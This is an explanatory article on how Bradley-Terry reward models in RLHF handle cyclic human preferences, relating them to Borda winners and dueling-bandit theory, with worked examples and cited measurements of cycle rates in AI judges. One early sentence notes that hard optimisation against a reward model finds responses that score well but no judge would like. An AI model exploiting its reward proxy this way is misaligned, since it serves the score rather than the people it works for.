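# Borda winners and preference cycles: what dueling-bandit theory implies for reward models trained on human comparisons

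## What are preference cycles, reward models and Borda winners?

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains AI assistants on people's choices between responses. A person sees two responses to the same prompt and picks the better one. Developers collect many thousands of these choices and use them to fit a reward model, which gives every response a single score. They then train the assistant to produce responses with high scores. The reward model usually follows the Bradley-Terry model, a formula from the statistics of paired comparisons.

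Scores rank responses from best to worst, but a group's preferences do not always form a ranking. Most people may prefer response A to response B, most may prefer B to C, and most may still prefer C to A. This is a preference cycle, and no set of scores can agree with all three majorities. Researchers face the same problem in dueling bandits, which are learning problems where a learner repeatedly picks two options and sees only which one won. Many of these researchers now aim for the Borda winner, the option with the highest average chance of beating the others, because it exists even when preferences form a cycle.

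### From human choices to a trained assistant

*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2026) describes the form of the pipeline that OpenAI established with InstructGPT in 2022. It starts with a language model that can only continue text and may well answer a question by adding more questions. Developers first train this model on roughly 10,000 questions with good answers, until it reliably replies like an assistant. Next they take a set of prompts (33,000 for InstructGPT), generate responses to each, and ask human judges which of two responses they prefer. They fit the reward model to these choices. The reward model is usually a copy of the same language model with a small extra layer at the end, which turns the model's internal representation of a prompt and a response into one number.

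In the last step the assistant generates responses to a set of prompts (31,000 for InstructGPT), the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement-learning algorithm adjusts the assistant so that high-scoring responses become more likely. The reward model is only a stand-in for human judgment, though, and hard optimisation against a stand-in tends to find responses that score well and that no judge would like. Developers therefore subtract a penalty for moving away from the starting model. Training looks for the policy π, a rule that assigns a probability to every possible response y to a prompt x, that maximises

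E[r(x,y)] − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref)

Here E is the average over prompts and over the assistant's own responses, r is the reward model's score, and π_ref is the starting model. KL, the Kullback-Leibler divergence, measures how far apart two probability distributions are, and β sets how strongly the objective penalizes that distance.

The ideal solution multiplies each response's starting probability by e^(r/β), where r is the response's score, and rescales the results so that they sum to one. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) uses this formula to show how much the outcome depends on the scores. If two responses start out equally likely and their scores differ by 0.5, the higher-scoring one becomes about 1.6 times as likely as the other when β is 1, and about 148 times as likely when β is 0.1. When β is small, a slight error in the reward model's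 scores can therefore almost completely change what the assistant writes.

Training recipes have become more elaborate since InstructGPT. In Lambert's account of practice in 2026, RLHF is one of several stages, alongside reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers and the merging of specialist models into one. Some developers also skip the separate reward model and train the assistant directly on the pairs of responses, a method called direct preference optimization. Developers still rely on preferences for qualities a program cannot check, such as whether an answer is tactful or suits its reader, and Lambert reports that most preference tuning relies on Bradley-Terry models.

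### One score per response

Let p(a,b) be the comparison probability: the chance that a randomly drawn judge prefers response a to response b for a given prompt. Leaving ties aside, p(a,b) + p(b,a) = 1. A Bradley-Terry reward model gives each response a score r and predicts

p(a,b) = σ(r(a) − r(b)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

The logistic function σ turns any number into a probability. Equal scores give a probability of 0.5, a lead of one point gives 0.73, and a lead of 2.2 points gives 0.9. Only the difference between scores matters, so adding ten points to every score would not change the probabilities.

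To fit the scores, developers look for those that make the recorded choices as probable as possible. For a single record, in which a judge chose response y_c and rejected response y_r, the loss is

−log σ(r(y_c) − r(y_r))

and training minimises the average of this loss over the whole dataset. If the two scores are equal, the loss is 0.69. If the chosen response leads by two points it drops to 0.13, and if the chosen response trails by two points it rises to 2.13, so confident mistakes are expensive. When judges split 60 to 40 over a pair, the average loss on that pair, taken by itself, is lowest at a gap of 0.41, which is exactly the gap at which the model predicts 0.6. With only two responses, then, the model can reproduce any degree of disagreement short of unanimity.

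The model can fail once there are three responses, because majority preferences can then form a cycle. The logistic function exceeds one half exactly when its input is positive, so the model predicts a majority for a over b exactly when r(a) > r(b). If it predicts majorities for A over B and for B over C, then r(A) > r(B) > r(C), so it must also predict a majority for A over C. Its predicted majorities are therefore transitive and cannot form a cycle, which would require r(A) > r(A).

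The formula also constrains the sizes of the majorities, because gaps add up. If 90% of judges prefer A to B, the gap between them is 2.20. If 60% prefer B to C, the gap is 0.41. The gap between A and C is then 2.60, and a model with those gaps predicts that 93% of judges prefer A to C, though the judges may in fact prefer C.

### How consistent judges produce a cycle

It would be natural to blame a cycle on careless judges. Halpern and colleagues describe the usual reading of preference data in much this spirit: judges are interchangeable, and where they conflict, their choices are noisy observations of one common truth. But cycles do not need carelessness. Take three judges who each have a complete and perfectly consistent ranking of three responses:

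- Judge 1 ranks them A, B, C.
- Judge 2 ranks them B, C, A.
- Judge 3 ranks them C, A, B.

Three judges might compare options A, B and C. Judges 1 and 3 prefer A to B, judges 1 and 2 prefer B to C, and judges 2 and 3 prefer C to A. The majority preferences form a cycle, although no individual judge's preferences do. The judges may care about different things, for example accuracy, brevity and tone. The Marquis de Condorcet described this paradox for elections in the eighteenth century. In *Contextual Dueling Bandits*, Dudík, Hofmann and colleagues (2015) make the same point about search engine users, whose preferences as a population need not be transitive even if each user's are.

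Cycles can also arise without disagreement between people. Wu, Jin and colleagues (2023), in *Borda Regret Minimization for Generalized Linear Dueling Bandits*, give the example of basketball teams, where the match-ups can favour one team over a second, the second over a third, and the third over the first. One judge's preferences can form a similar cycle if the judge attends to factual errors when comparing A with B and to length when comparing C with A.

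### Three responses and four ideas of the best

Different definitions of the best response can give different results. In this example, three responses, A, B and C, answer the same prompt, with p(A,B) = 0.9, p(B,C) = 0.6 and p(C,A) = 0.6. Each entry in the table is the chance that the response at the left beats the response at the top.

| | against A | against B | against C | Borda score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
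| **A** | – | 0.9 | 0.4 | 0.65 |
| **B** | 0.1 | – | 0.6 | 0.35 |
| **C** | 0.6 | 0.4 | – | 0.50 |

A beats B by a landslide, B beats C narrowly, and C beats A narrowly. These numbers were chosen for convenience and are slightly more circular than consistent judges could produce. A judge with a consistent ranking can agree with at most two of the three preferences "A over B", "B over C" and "C over A", so if every judge were consistent, the three probabilities would sum to at most 2. Here they sum to 2.1, so at least one judge in ten holds all three preferences at once. The definitions below do not depend on judges being consistent.

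The most demanding notion is the Condorcet winner, a response that beats every other response with probability above one half. The example has none, because A loses to C, B loses to A, and C loses to B. *Best-of-Both-Worlds Multi-Dueling Bandits* (2026) cites MSLR-WEB10k, a web-search ranking dataset, as a real case without one. Unless some pairs are exactly tied, a missing Condorcet winner implies a cycle. Every option then loses to some other option, so moving repeatedly from an option to one that beats it must eventually lead back to an option already visited. A cycle doesn't rule out a Condorcet winner, since mediocre responses can form a cycle while one excellent response beats them all.

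The Copeland winner is the response that wins the most pairwise majority contests. One always exists, as *Copeland Dueling Bandits* points out, but it need not be unique. In the example, each response wins exactly one contest, so all three tie. The Copeland rule ignores margins, so A's 90% victory over B counts the same as B's 60% victory over C.

The Borda score keeps the margins. For a response a among K responses, it is the average probability of beating one of the others:

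Borda(a) = [sum of p(a,b) over all b other than a] / (K − 1)

The Borda score is (0.9 + 0.4) / 2 = 0.65 for A, (0.1 + 0.6) / 2 = 0.35 for B, and (0.6 + 0.4) / 2 = 0.50 for C. A is the Borda winner even though 60% of judges prefer C to A, because its large margin over B outweighs its narrow loss to C. For the three judges above, all three responses score 0.50, and a tie is the right result because those rankings give no reason to favor any response.

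The name comes from Jean-Charles de Borda, an eighteenth-century contemporary of Condorcet. Borda's voting rule gives a candidate one point for every rival ranked below it on a ballot. The Borda score is the candidate's average points per ballot divided by the number of rivals. Some authors, including Wu and colleagues, also count a comparison of each option with itself as one half. This moves the scores towards one half (A, C and B would get 0.60, 0.50 and 0.40) but keeps their order. The order can change if the opponents do, so the score has to be defined for a particular set of opponents. Halpern and colleagues define it relative to the distribution that the competing responses come from, called the opponent distribution. In this example, that distribution is uniform over the other responses.

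A Borda winner always exists, because any finite list of averages has a largest member, but it may differ from the Condorcet winner when there is one. Suppose X beats both Y and Z with probability 0.55, and Y beats Z with probability 0.95. X is the Condorcet winner with a Borda score of 0.55, but Y scores 0.70, almost entirely because it beats Z so often. Anyone who thinks majorities should decide will see this as a defect, and *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) lists it among the known failures that reward models may inherit from the Borda rule. *Best-of-Both-Worlds Multi-Dueling Bandits* argues that when the two winners differ, the Borda winner can reflect the underlying preferences better and is less sensitive to errors in the estimated probabilities.

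The three-response example illustrates the claim about errors. Suppose the true value of p(C,A) were 0.51 and a sample of judges put it at 0.49. With the true value, there is no Condorcet winner and the Copeland rule gives a tie. With the estimate, A beats both other responses and wins under both rules, but its Borda score only moves from 0.695 to 0.705. It is harder to settle whether the Borda winner reflects preferences better, because that depends on whether a large majority should count for more than a narrow one. A 90% majority might mean that people care a great deal, or only that nearly everyone has the same mild preference.

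One can also choose a probability distribution over responses instead of a single response. A maximal lottery, which Dudík and colleagues call a von Neumann winner, is a distribution that no other distribution beats more than half the time.

### Dueling bandits

"Bandit" is an old name for a slot machine. In the standard bandit problem, a gambler faces several machines with unknown average payouts, pulls one arm at a time, and tries to lose as little as possible while finding out which machine is best. The gambler must balance exploration, trying arms that might be better, against exploitation, pulling the arm that has paid best so far. In a dueling bandit, the learner picks two arms in each round and observes only which one won, not any payouts.

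The dueling-bandit problem came out of research on search engines. In *Interactively Optimizing Information Retrieval Systems as a Dueling Bandits Problem*, Yue and Joachims (2009) wanted a search engine to learn from its users' behaviour. They saw no reliable way to tell from a click how good a page of results was, because people tend to click on results near the top whether or not they are relevant. A comparison is easier to get, because the engine can merge the results of two ranking methods into one list and use the clicks as an indication of which method the user prefers. Around the same time, Yue, Broder and colleagues studied the version with a fixed number of options in *The K-armed Dueling Bandits Problem*. Their standard example is a company that installs an internal search engine for a new customer and has to find out which of several built-in ranking methods suits that customer's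 documents. Recommender systems raise the same problem, because viewers find it easier to say which of two films they prefer than to give either one a score.

These experiments run on real users, who are worse off each time they are shown a poor option. Regret is the running total of that loss. Yue and Joachims measured it, roughly, by the share of users who would have preferred the best option to the ones they got. When the target is the Borda winner, the loss in a round is instead the amount by which the Borda scores of the two chosen options fall short of the Borda winner's. In the three-response example, comparing A with B adds 0.30 to the regret, all of it from B's shortfall. Comparing A with itself adds no regret but gives the learner no information.

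RLHF is similar to the dueling-bandit setting but not identical. Lambert notes that its structure resembles a bandit problem because, in the standard set-up, the assistant answers a prompt, receives one score for the whole response, and moves on to an unrelated prompt. But in the basic recipe, developers collect the comparisons before training, whereas a dueling-bandit learner uses every earlier result to choose the next comparison and is penalized for the weak options it selects while learning.

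All of this presupposes that one option is best. In early work, Yue and colleagues ensured this by assuming a total order over the options, with probabilities that respect it, which rules out cycles. They gave the Bradley-Terry model as an example that meets these requirements. *Replicable Dueling Bandits* (2026) still assumes a strict preference order for its results on finite sets of options. A weaker and very common assumption is that a Condorcet winner exists, which permits cycles among the other options. *Preference-based Online Learning with Dueling Bandits* (Busa-Fekete, Hüllermeier and El Mesaoudi-Paul, 2018) observes that numerical rewards automatically give the learner an order of the options, while comparisons do not.

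According to *From Dueling Bandits to Episodic MDPs* (2025), recent work has turned to the Borda winner because preferences can be cyclic, in which case there may be no Condorcet winner and no underlying utility that the comparisons could reveal. The Borda winner requires neither, and it is simple to estimate because a response's win rate against randomly drawn opponents equals its Borda score, apart from sampling error.

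The fact that a Borda winner always exists is a weak reason to train an assistant towards it. *Beyond RLHF and NLHF* (2025) argues that when a population has no Condorcet winner, a single response with the highest Borda score represents that population badly, because one fixed answer cannot express a lack of consensus. Training towards the Borda winner may also differ less from current practice than it seems to, since Halpern and colleagues prove that, under idealised conditions, a fitted Bradley-Terry model already ranks responses by their Borda scores.

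## How often do comparisons of AI responses form cycles?

The Bradley-Terry model cannot represent cycles, but this matters only if cycles occur. The direct measurements so far come from AI judges, which are language models that developers use instead of people to pick the better of two responses. With ordinary prompts, these judges produce a cycle in roughly 5% to 11% of small sets of responses, and much of that could be random error. One theoretical result implies that cycles are almost certain once there are enough responses, but a large survey of election polls found none.

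### Noise, mixed criteria and disagreement

Noise alone can produce many cycles. Suppose 60% of judges prefer A to B, 60% prefer B to C and 69% prefer A to C, as a Bradley-Terry model would predict. The population's preferences contain no cycle, but if a developer asks a different judge about each pair, the three answers form a cycle 22% of the time. If the developer asks 101 judges about each pair and takes the majority answer, the rate falls below 0.1%.

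A cycle can also come from one judge who applies different criteria in different comparisons, or from consistent judges who disagree, as in Condorcet's example. To tell these causes apart, a researcher would need the same judges to compare every pair in a set of at least three responses more than once. Cycles caused by noise should appear in some repetitions and not others. If one judge's cycle recurs, that judge is probably mixing criteria. If each judge's choices form a ranking but the majority preferences form a cycle, the cause is disagreement. A dataset with only one comparison per prompt cannot show a cycle.

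In *Can LLMs Rank?*, Pokharel, Farabi and colleagues (2026) apply part of this test to AI judges that rank people for scarce resources, such as housing for homeless households. They count the triples that form a cycle within one run of comparisons, and separately measure how well the rankings from two runs agree. Neither measure implies the other. A judge that picked a random ranking at the start of each run and followed it throughout would never produce a cycle, but its rankings would differ between runs. Another judge might repeat the same cycle in every run. Of the three model families they tested, Llama was always the most consistent within a run, but Qwen's rankings agreed best between runs.

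Some kinds of noise produce cycles that survive repeated comparisons, so repetition is an imperfect test. Wang, Zhang and Choi (2025), in *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution*, study AI judges that spread their probability over several scores for each response, and note that preferences computed from these distributions can be intransitive. Suppose a judge gives A a score of 2, 4 or 9 with equal probability, gives B 1, 6 or 8, and gives C 3, 5 or 7. All three average 5, yet A outscores B in five of the nine combinations, B outscores C in five of nine, and C outscores A in five of nine. More repetitions would confirm this cycle, whereas averaging each response's scores before comparing them would produce a three-way tie.

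### The theorem that cycles are almost certain

In *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences*, Liu, Long and colleagues (2025) make the theoretical case that cycles are common. They require only that a reward model give the higher score to whichever response in a pair the majority prefers, whatever the size of the majority, which is a weaker condition than the Bradley-Terry formula. Leaving ties aside, they prove that such scores exist if and only if there is no cycle. A set without cycles always has a Condorcet winner, so the scores can be built by giving that response the top score, setting it aside, and repeating with the rest. They also prove that any longer cycle contains a cycle of three, so it is enough to check triples.

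They then calculate how likely a cycle is when m judges each rank n responses. They begin by assuming that every judge draws a ranking at random, with all possible rankings equally likely. For three or more judges and three or more responses, the probability of a cycle is at least

1 − c₁ · e^(−c₂n)

where c₁ and c₂ are positive constants. The shortfall from certainty therefore shrinks exponentially as responses are added. A rough calculation shows why. Divide 30 responses into ten separate groups of three. When three judges rank at random, each group has a 1 in 18 chance of forming a cycle, independently of the other groups, so the chance of at least one cycle is 44%. With 120 responses it is 90%. The true chances are higher still, because this count ignores cycles that cross between groups. Under the same assumption the chance of a Condorcet winner falls towards zero, roughly in proportion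 to 1/√n for three judges.

Random rankings poorly describe how people judge AI responses, because they imply that no response is better than any other and that every comparison probability is one half. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that this assumption can be unrealistic and extend the result to the Luce model, in which some responses are better than others. Each response i has a positive weight λᵢ. A judge ranks the responses by picking a first choice with probability proportional to the weights, then a second from the rest in the same way, and so on. The exponential bound still holds if the weights stay within fixed limits, but the constants now depend on those limits and on the number of judges.

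The Luce model is an odd choice for an argument against reward models. As Liu and colleagues show, it is equivalent to giving each response a random waiting time, exponentially distributed with rate λᵢ, and ranking the shortest wait first. It follows that a randomly drawn judge prefers response i to response j with probability

λᵢ / (λᵢ + λⱼ)

This is the Bradley-Terry formula, with the logarithm of the weight as the score. In the population that the theorem describes, the comparison probabilities contain no cycle, and a Bradley-Terry reward model can fit them perfectly. Cycles appear only in the majority votes of a small panel, where chance decides many close comparisons. For any fixed set of responses with unequal weights, a large enough panel would eliminate the cycles. The theorem instead fixes the number of judges and lets the number of responses grow. Because quality stays within the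 same limits, more and more responses are nearly equal in quality.

So the theorem is good evidence that a few judges' majority votes over a large pool of responses will contain cycles, but not that the underlying population's preferences do. Liu and colleagues also point out that in practice judges usually rank only a few responses.

### What election polls suggest

Barbaro and Kurella (2025), in *On the prevalence of Condorcet's paradox*, examined 253 electoral polls from 59 countries and found no robust evidence of a cycle in any of them. Liu and colleagues randomly drew the shares of judges who hold each of the six possible rankings of three responses, and about 6% of the draws gave a cycle. At that rate, 253 polls with three parties each would contain about 15 cycles, and polls with more parties would contain more.

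Cycles may be unusually rare in politics, however. The economist Duncan Black showed that majority preferences cannot cycle if all voters place the parties on the same left-right line and each prefers parties nearer to their own position. Comparisons of answers to a factual question may also rarely cycle if judges mostly care about accuracy. When the request is for advice or a short story, judges can trade off accuracy, length, tone and originality in ways that don't fit on a single line.

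Elections also have few options, so they are a reasonable guide to the small sets of responses that judges compare. They are a weaker guide to training, where the assistant can write any of an enormous number of responses and the reward model has to score whatever it writes. Four responses contain 4 triples, ten contain 120, and a hundred contain 161,700. Even if real cycles were very rare among triples, a large pool of responses could easily contain some.

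### Measurements on AI judges

*Voting with the Graph* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) defines the cycle incidence rate as the share of prompts for which a judge's choices contain at least one cycle. It measures this rate on RewardBench 2, a benchmark with one good response and three worse ones for each prompt. The judge compares all six pairs and may declare a tie. *Pairwise or Pointwise?* (Tripathi, Wadhwa and colleagues, 2025) reports a similar check on UltraFeedback, a public collection of prompts and responses. It counts every case in which the judge preferred A to B and B to C but not A to C, including ties between A and C.

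| Judge | Responses | Share of cases with a cycle or intransitivity |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | RewardBench 2, four per prompt | 5.0% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | RewardBench 2, four per prompt | 8.2% |
| Qwen3-32B, with four different instructions | RewardBench 2, four per prompt | 2.3% to 6.7% |
| Llama-3-70B | UltraFeedback | 7.6% |
| Llama-3-8B | UltraFeedback | 10.8% |

*Voting with the Graph* summarises the cycle rates across its judges as 5% to 9%. Elsewhere it says that leading judges reach at most 6.7%, which conflicts with the 8.2% for DeepSeek-V3.2. The 6.7% matches the rate for Qwen3-32B under the longest and most detailed of the four instructions.

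These rates are low compared with guessing. A judge that tossed a coin for each of the six pairs would produce a cycle in 62.5% of four-response sets. Without ties, a four-response set that contains a cycle has one or two cyclic triples out of four, so if 8.2% of sets contain a cycle, only 2% to 4% of triples are cyclic. Incidence rates are therefore comparable only between sets of the same size.

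The frequency of cycles also depends on how readily the judge declares a tie. Qwen3-32B produced cycles for 2.3% of prompts when told to choose a tie whenever it was in doubt, and for 5.7% to 6.7% when encouraged to find a winner. But with the tie instruction it also picked out the good response less often, in 76.8% of comparisons instead of 82.0% to 85.7%, so fewer cycles don't necessarily mean a better judge.

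The incidence rate also doesn't show where in the ranking a cycle lies. If the good response beats the other three and those three form a cycle, the cycle still affects the scores a reward model learns, but the best response is clear. A cycle that includes the top responses, as in the three-response example, is a bigger problem.

### How much of this is noise?

Liu, Zhang and colleagues argue that most of the cycles they found come from random errors. They assume that the responses have a true ranking and that each judgment independently follows it with the same probability p, above one half. Under this model, wrong judgments tend to appear in more cycles than right ones, by a factor of roughly p/(1 − p) when the error reverses two responses that are far apart in the ranking. In simulations with 8 to 12 responses, they tested a method that removes judgments that conflict with the overall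 order. Of the judgments it removed, 85% were errors, compared with 20% of all judgments.

This shows that the method finds errors when errors cause the cycles, but not that errors cause cycles in real judges, because a model with a true ranking has no other source of cycles. Liu, Zhang and colleagues list a true ranking and mostly random error among the conditions for their result, and they accept that responses with different strengths could produce genuine cycles. They also point to a training experiment in which the trained model scored 51.0% on Arena-Hard, a benchmark of difficult prompts, when they reversed a randomly chosen judgment in each cycle, and 51.6% when they removed one instead. They read this as a sign that the judge was uncertain rather than firmly mistaken. However, scores varied by about one point between runs, so the difference may be due to chance.

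Still, noise is a plausible explanation, because a small amount is enough. A judge that followed a fixed ranking of four responses but erred at random on 2% to 3% of comparisons would produce cycles in about 6% to 9% of sets. Pokharel and colleagues cite earlier studies in which cycles were more common among items of similar quality and with weaker judges, as expected if noise were the cause. If that pattern holds, models released since these measurements may produce fewer cycles.

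Tripathi and colleagues give another reason to expect noise in comparisons of similar responses. They gave AI judges pairs of responses that followed a set of formatting instructions equally well. When the judges scored each response separately, 85% to 93% of pairs received identical scores. When the same judges compared the two responses directly, they declared a tie at most 7.3% of the time, so something other than the formatting instructions decided the remaining comparisons.

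Cycles may also have a systematic cause. In a second experiment, Tripathi and colleagues rewrote the losing response of a pair in a more assertive, wordy or flattering style without changing its content. This flipped about 35% of the judges' direct comparisons, against 9% when the judges scored responses separately. A judge swayed by style in some comparisons and by content in others could produce the same cycle every time. Averaging repeated judgments should sharply reduce cycles caused by independent errors, but cycles caused by mixed criteria should remain.

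### The missing human evidence

None of these cycle rates comes from human judges, so they don't show how often people's comparisons of AI responses form cycles. Chatbot Arena, the best-known public source of human votes, is not well suited to measuring this. Visitors enter their own prompts and vote between answers from two models, so the site rarely collects votes on all three pairs among three responses to the same prompt. The votes could reveal a cycle among models, averaged over many prompts, but that would not imply a cycle on any single prompt, because each prompt could have a consistent ranking, as each voter does in Condorcet's example.

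MT-Bench, a set of test questions with human judgments, would be a better place to start. Wang and colleagues describe the dataset as having 160 prompts with six responses each, which makes 2,400 possible pairs. People have judged 1,814 of these pairs, and the judges were unanimous on 1,132, or 62%. Disagreement is therefore common, but whether it creates cycles depends more on its pattern than its amount. If judges' choices vary around a shared ranking, they can disagree often without their majority preferences forming a cycle.

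## Does a Bradley-Terry reward model already rank by Borda score?

Under ideal conditions, a Bradley-Terry reward model ranks responses in exactly the order of their Borda scores. This requires that the developer has unlimited comparisons, lets every response have its own score, and draws both responses in each pair independently from one distribution. The result holds even when preferences form a cycle, which no set of scores can describe correctly. The model will then be wrong about some pairs, but its errors cancel out in a way that preserves the Borda ranking.

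### Why the two rankings agree

Take a single prompt and let D(a) be the probability of drawing response a. With unlimited data, judges' recorded choices occur at their true rates, and the average loss is

L(r) = − Σ D(a) · D(b) · p(a,b) · log σ(r(a) − r(b))

where the sum runs over all ordered pairs of responses a and b. Training looks for the scores that make L as small as possible. At the minimum, a tiny change to any one score makes no difference to the loss, so the derivative of L with respect to each score is zero.

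The logistic function makes this derivative unusually simple, because the slope of log σ(z) is 1 − σ(z), which equals σ(−z). Response a appears in the sum both as the winner and as the loser of its comparisons. Adding up both kinds of term, and using p(a,b) + p(b,a) = 1, gives

∂L/∂r(a) = D(a) · Σ D(b) · [σ(r(a) − r(b)) − p(a,b)]

where the sum now runs over the opponents b. Each bracket is the model's prediction of how often a beats b, minus how often a really beats b. Setting the derivative to zero gives

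Σ D(b) · σ(r(a) − r(b)) = Σ D(b) · p(a,b) = Borda(a)

The left side is a's average predicted win rate, and the right side is its actual average win rate, which is the Borda score. The model can overrate a against one opponent only if it underrates a against another. Independent draws will sometimes pair a response with itself, but the predicted and actual win rates are then both one half, so these pairs don't affect the fit.

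We still need to show that a higher Borda score means a higher fitted score. Let f(t) = Σ D(b) · σ(t − r(b)), the average win rate the model would predict for a response with score t. Every term rises with t, so f does too. By the equation above, the same f gives Borda(a) = f(r(a)) for every response a, so r(a) > r(b) exactly when Borda(a) > Borda(b). Halpern and colleagues give the proof in this form. It does not assume that the judges follow the Bradley-Terry formula.

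The last step works only if the curve always rises. *Isotonic Bradley-Terry Model for Paired Comparison Data* (2026) replaces the logistic function with a curve learned from the data, which may be flat in places. Two responses can then have different fitted scores but identical predicted win rates, and the paper recommends ranking by Borda score instead of by fitted score.

The proof also assumes that the loss has a minimum at finite scores. If every judge prefers A to everything else, no finite score for A is high enough, because σ never reaches 1. Newman (2022), in *Efficient computation of rankings from pairwise comparisons*, gives the condition that rules this out: a chain of recorded wins must lead from every response to every other. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, guarantee a finite solution by adding a small penalty on large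 scores. With uniformly drawn pairs, the penalty keeps the predicted averages from matching the Borda scores exactly, but the order stays the same.

*Strategic Candidacy in Generative AI Arenas* (2026) proves the result for a finite set of votes, rather than unlimited data, as long as every pair of responses has been compared equally often. The fitted scores then rank the responses by their recorded wins, and more data only brings those wins closer to the true Borda scores. The paper warns that the two rankings may differ if some pairs have been compared more often than others.

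### The three-response example

In the three-response example, the Borda scores are 0.65 for A, 0.50 for C and 0.35 for B. With uniformly drawn pairs, the fitted scores are about 0.417 for A, 0 for C and −0.417 for B.

| Pair | Predicted | True | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| A beats B | 70% | 90% | −20 points |
| A beats C | 60% | 40% | +20 points |
| C beats B | 60% | 40% | +20 points |

The model underestimates A's chance of beating B by the same amount as it overestimates A's chance of beating C, so A's predicted average is still 0.65. The errors for B and C cancel in the same way. The model therefore ranks by Borda score, although it predicts the wrong majority in two of the three pairs. Its average loss on those two pairs is 0.76, worse than the 0.69 it would get by predicting a probability of 0.5 for every comparison.

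This ranking also isn't the one that agrees with judges most often. Using the fitted scores to guess which response a random judge would choose would be right 57% of the time, averaged over the three pairs, while using the order A, B, C would be right 63% of the time. Bradley-Terry training fits the sizes of the win rates rather than maximizing correct guesses, and B's average win rate is too low for B to rank above C.

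Zermelo's algorithm, a standard way of fitting the model, shows how closely the two sets of scores are related. It works with strengths, which are e raised to the power of each score. As Newman describes it, the algorithm starts from any set of strengths and repeatedly replaces each one with

(number of wins) / Σ [(number of comparisons with b) / (own strength + b's strength)]

where the sum runs over the opponents b. In the example, with every pair weighted equally and all three strengths starting at 1, the first round gives 1.3 for A, 1.0 for C and 0.7 for B. These are exactly twice the Borda scores. Later rounds stretch the gaps until the strengths settle at about 1.52, 1 and 0.66, but the order never changes.

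### What the fit discards

A developer cannot tell from the fitted scores alone whether the preferences behind them form a cycle. Suppose p(A,B), p(B,C) and p(C,A) all fell by 0.2, to 0.7, 0.4 and 0.4. Each response would do worse against one opponent and better against the other by the same amount, so the Borda scores, and therefore the fitted scores, would stay the same. But the cycle would disappear, because A would now beat both B and C, and C would beat B.

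Fitting a Bradley-Terry model erases a perfectly symmetric cycle. In Condorcet's example of three judges, the responses tie on Borda score, so their fitted scores are equal and the model predicts an even split on every pair. The result would be the same if the majorities were 99% instead of two thirds.

Hamilton, Tawn and Firth (2023) explain in *The many routes to the ubiquitous Bradley-Terry model* that the Bradley-Terry predictions have the greatest entropy of any that match every response's observed number of wins. Entropy measures uncertainty, so this roughly means that the predictions assume as little as possible beyond those totals. When every pair has been compared equally often, the totals are the Borda scores on a different scale. The fitted model's predictions for individual pairs are then the least committal ones consistent with the Borda scores.

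A Bradley-Terry model can also mispredict which option a majority prefers when there is no cycle. *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* (Maura-Rivero, Lanctot and colleagues, 2025) describes five people choosing among colours. Two rank them red, green, blue, and three rank them blue, red, green. Blue beats both other colours by three votes to two, but red has the highest Borda score because everyone prefers it to green. Fitting a Bradley-Terry model to these votes gives red a score about 0.31 higher than blue's, so the model predicts that 58% of people prefer red to blue, when 60% prefer blue. Maura-Rivero and colleagues see this as a serious fault because blue is the majority's first choice.

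The agreement with Borda depends on using the logistic curve and fitting by maximum likelihood, which means choosing the scores that make the recorded choices most probable. Glickman, in *Introductory note to 1928*, credits Bühlmann and Huber with proving in 1963 that, among models based on score differences, only Bradley-Terry always ranks by total wins. The older Thurstone model uses the normal curve. Its fitting equations weight errors by how lopsided the predicted outcome is for each pair, so the predicted and observed average win rates need not match. Hamilton and colleagues note that the two models usually give very similar fits in practice.

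How the model is fitted can matter more. Some methods estimate Bradley-Terry strengths by simulating a walk that tends to move from each response to ones that beat it, and rank responses by how much time the walk spends on each. This gives the Borda order if the Bradley-Terry formula is true, but *Minimax Hypothesis Testing for the Bradley-Terry-Luce Model* (2024) proves that if the formula is false, the walk can rank two responses in the opposite order from their Borda scores, even when those scores are clearly different.

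### From chess tournaments to reward models

The result is almost a century old. The mathematician Ernst Zermelo wanted to rank chess players in tournaments that had stopped before everyone had played the same number of games. In his 1929 paper, published in English as *The Evaluation of Tournament Results as a Maximization Problem in Probability Theory* (2001), he remarks that counting wins works well for complete tournaments but fails completely for broken-off ones. He proposed the formula now named after Bradley and Terry, and chose the playing strengths that made the observed results most probable. As Glickman recounts, Zermelo proved that when every player meets every other equally often, the fitted strengths rank the players by their total wins.

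According to David and Edwards's *The Evaluation of Tournament Outcomes* (2001), statisticians overlooked the paper until the mid-1960s. Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry independently developed the same model in 1952. Lester Ford proved the ranking result again in 1957, apparently without knowing of either earlier paper.

Halpern and colleagues point out that these authors all assumed the results really followed the model, and they describe *Relationships between Borda voting and Zermelo ranking* (Anderson, Dandurova and colleagues, 2009) as coming closest to the modern theorem, which drops that assumption. Dropping it is a small mathematical change but matters a great deal for reward models, because judges of AI responses may want different things, whereas a chess player's results may be noisy signs of a single underlying strength.

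In 2023, Siththaranjan and colleagues applied the theorem to RLHF to study what they call hidden context, meaning anything that affects a judge's choice but is not part of the reward model's input. One example is the judge's identity. Another is the judge's criterion. In a dataset published by Anthropic, some judges chose the more helpful response and others the more harmless one, but a reward model trained on the combined data doesn't receive the criterion behind each choice. In such cases p(a,b) averages over the judges and criteria, and the theorem shows that the fitted scores rank the responses by their average p(a,b) across opponents.

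Judges can therefore have a reason to lie. Someone who wants C to win in the three-response example could claim to prefer B to A. That would lower A's Borda score without changing C's, so A's lead over C would shrink in the fitted reward model. Siththaranjan and colleagues consider this a weakness of RLHF whenever judges know that their answers will shape the assistant.

### From scores to the assistant's behaviour

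The assistant's training uses the sizes of the scores as well as their order. Under the ideal solution to the training objective, the ratio of a response's new probability to its old one is

π(a) / π_ref(a) = e^(r(a)/β) / Z

where β is again the penalty strength and Z is the same for every response. Since r(a) rises with the Borda score, this ratio does too, as Halpern and colleagues observe. Training therefore gives the Borda winner the largest proportional increase.

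That doesn't necessarily make the Borda winner the most likely response. Suppose the starting model writes C 99% of the time and A 1% of the time, and never writes B. With β = 0.1 and the fitted scores from the example, training raises A's probability to only about 40%. If the developer removes the penalty, the best policy always gives the response with the highest Borda score, whatever the starting probabilities, as *Beyond RLHF and NLHF* notes.

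Using Borda scores directly as rewards would keep the order of these ratios but change their sizes. The table shows the result for the three-response example when all three responses start equally likely.

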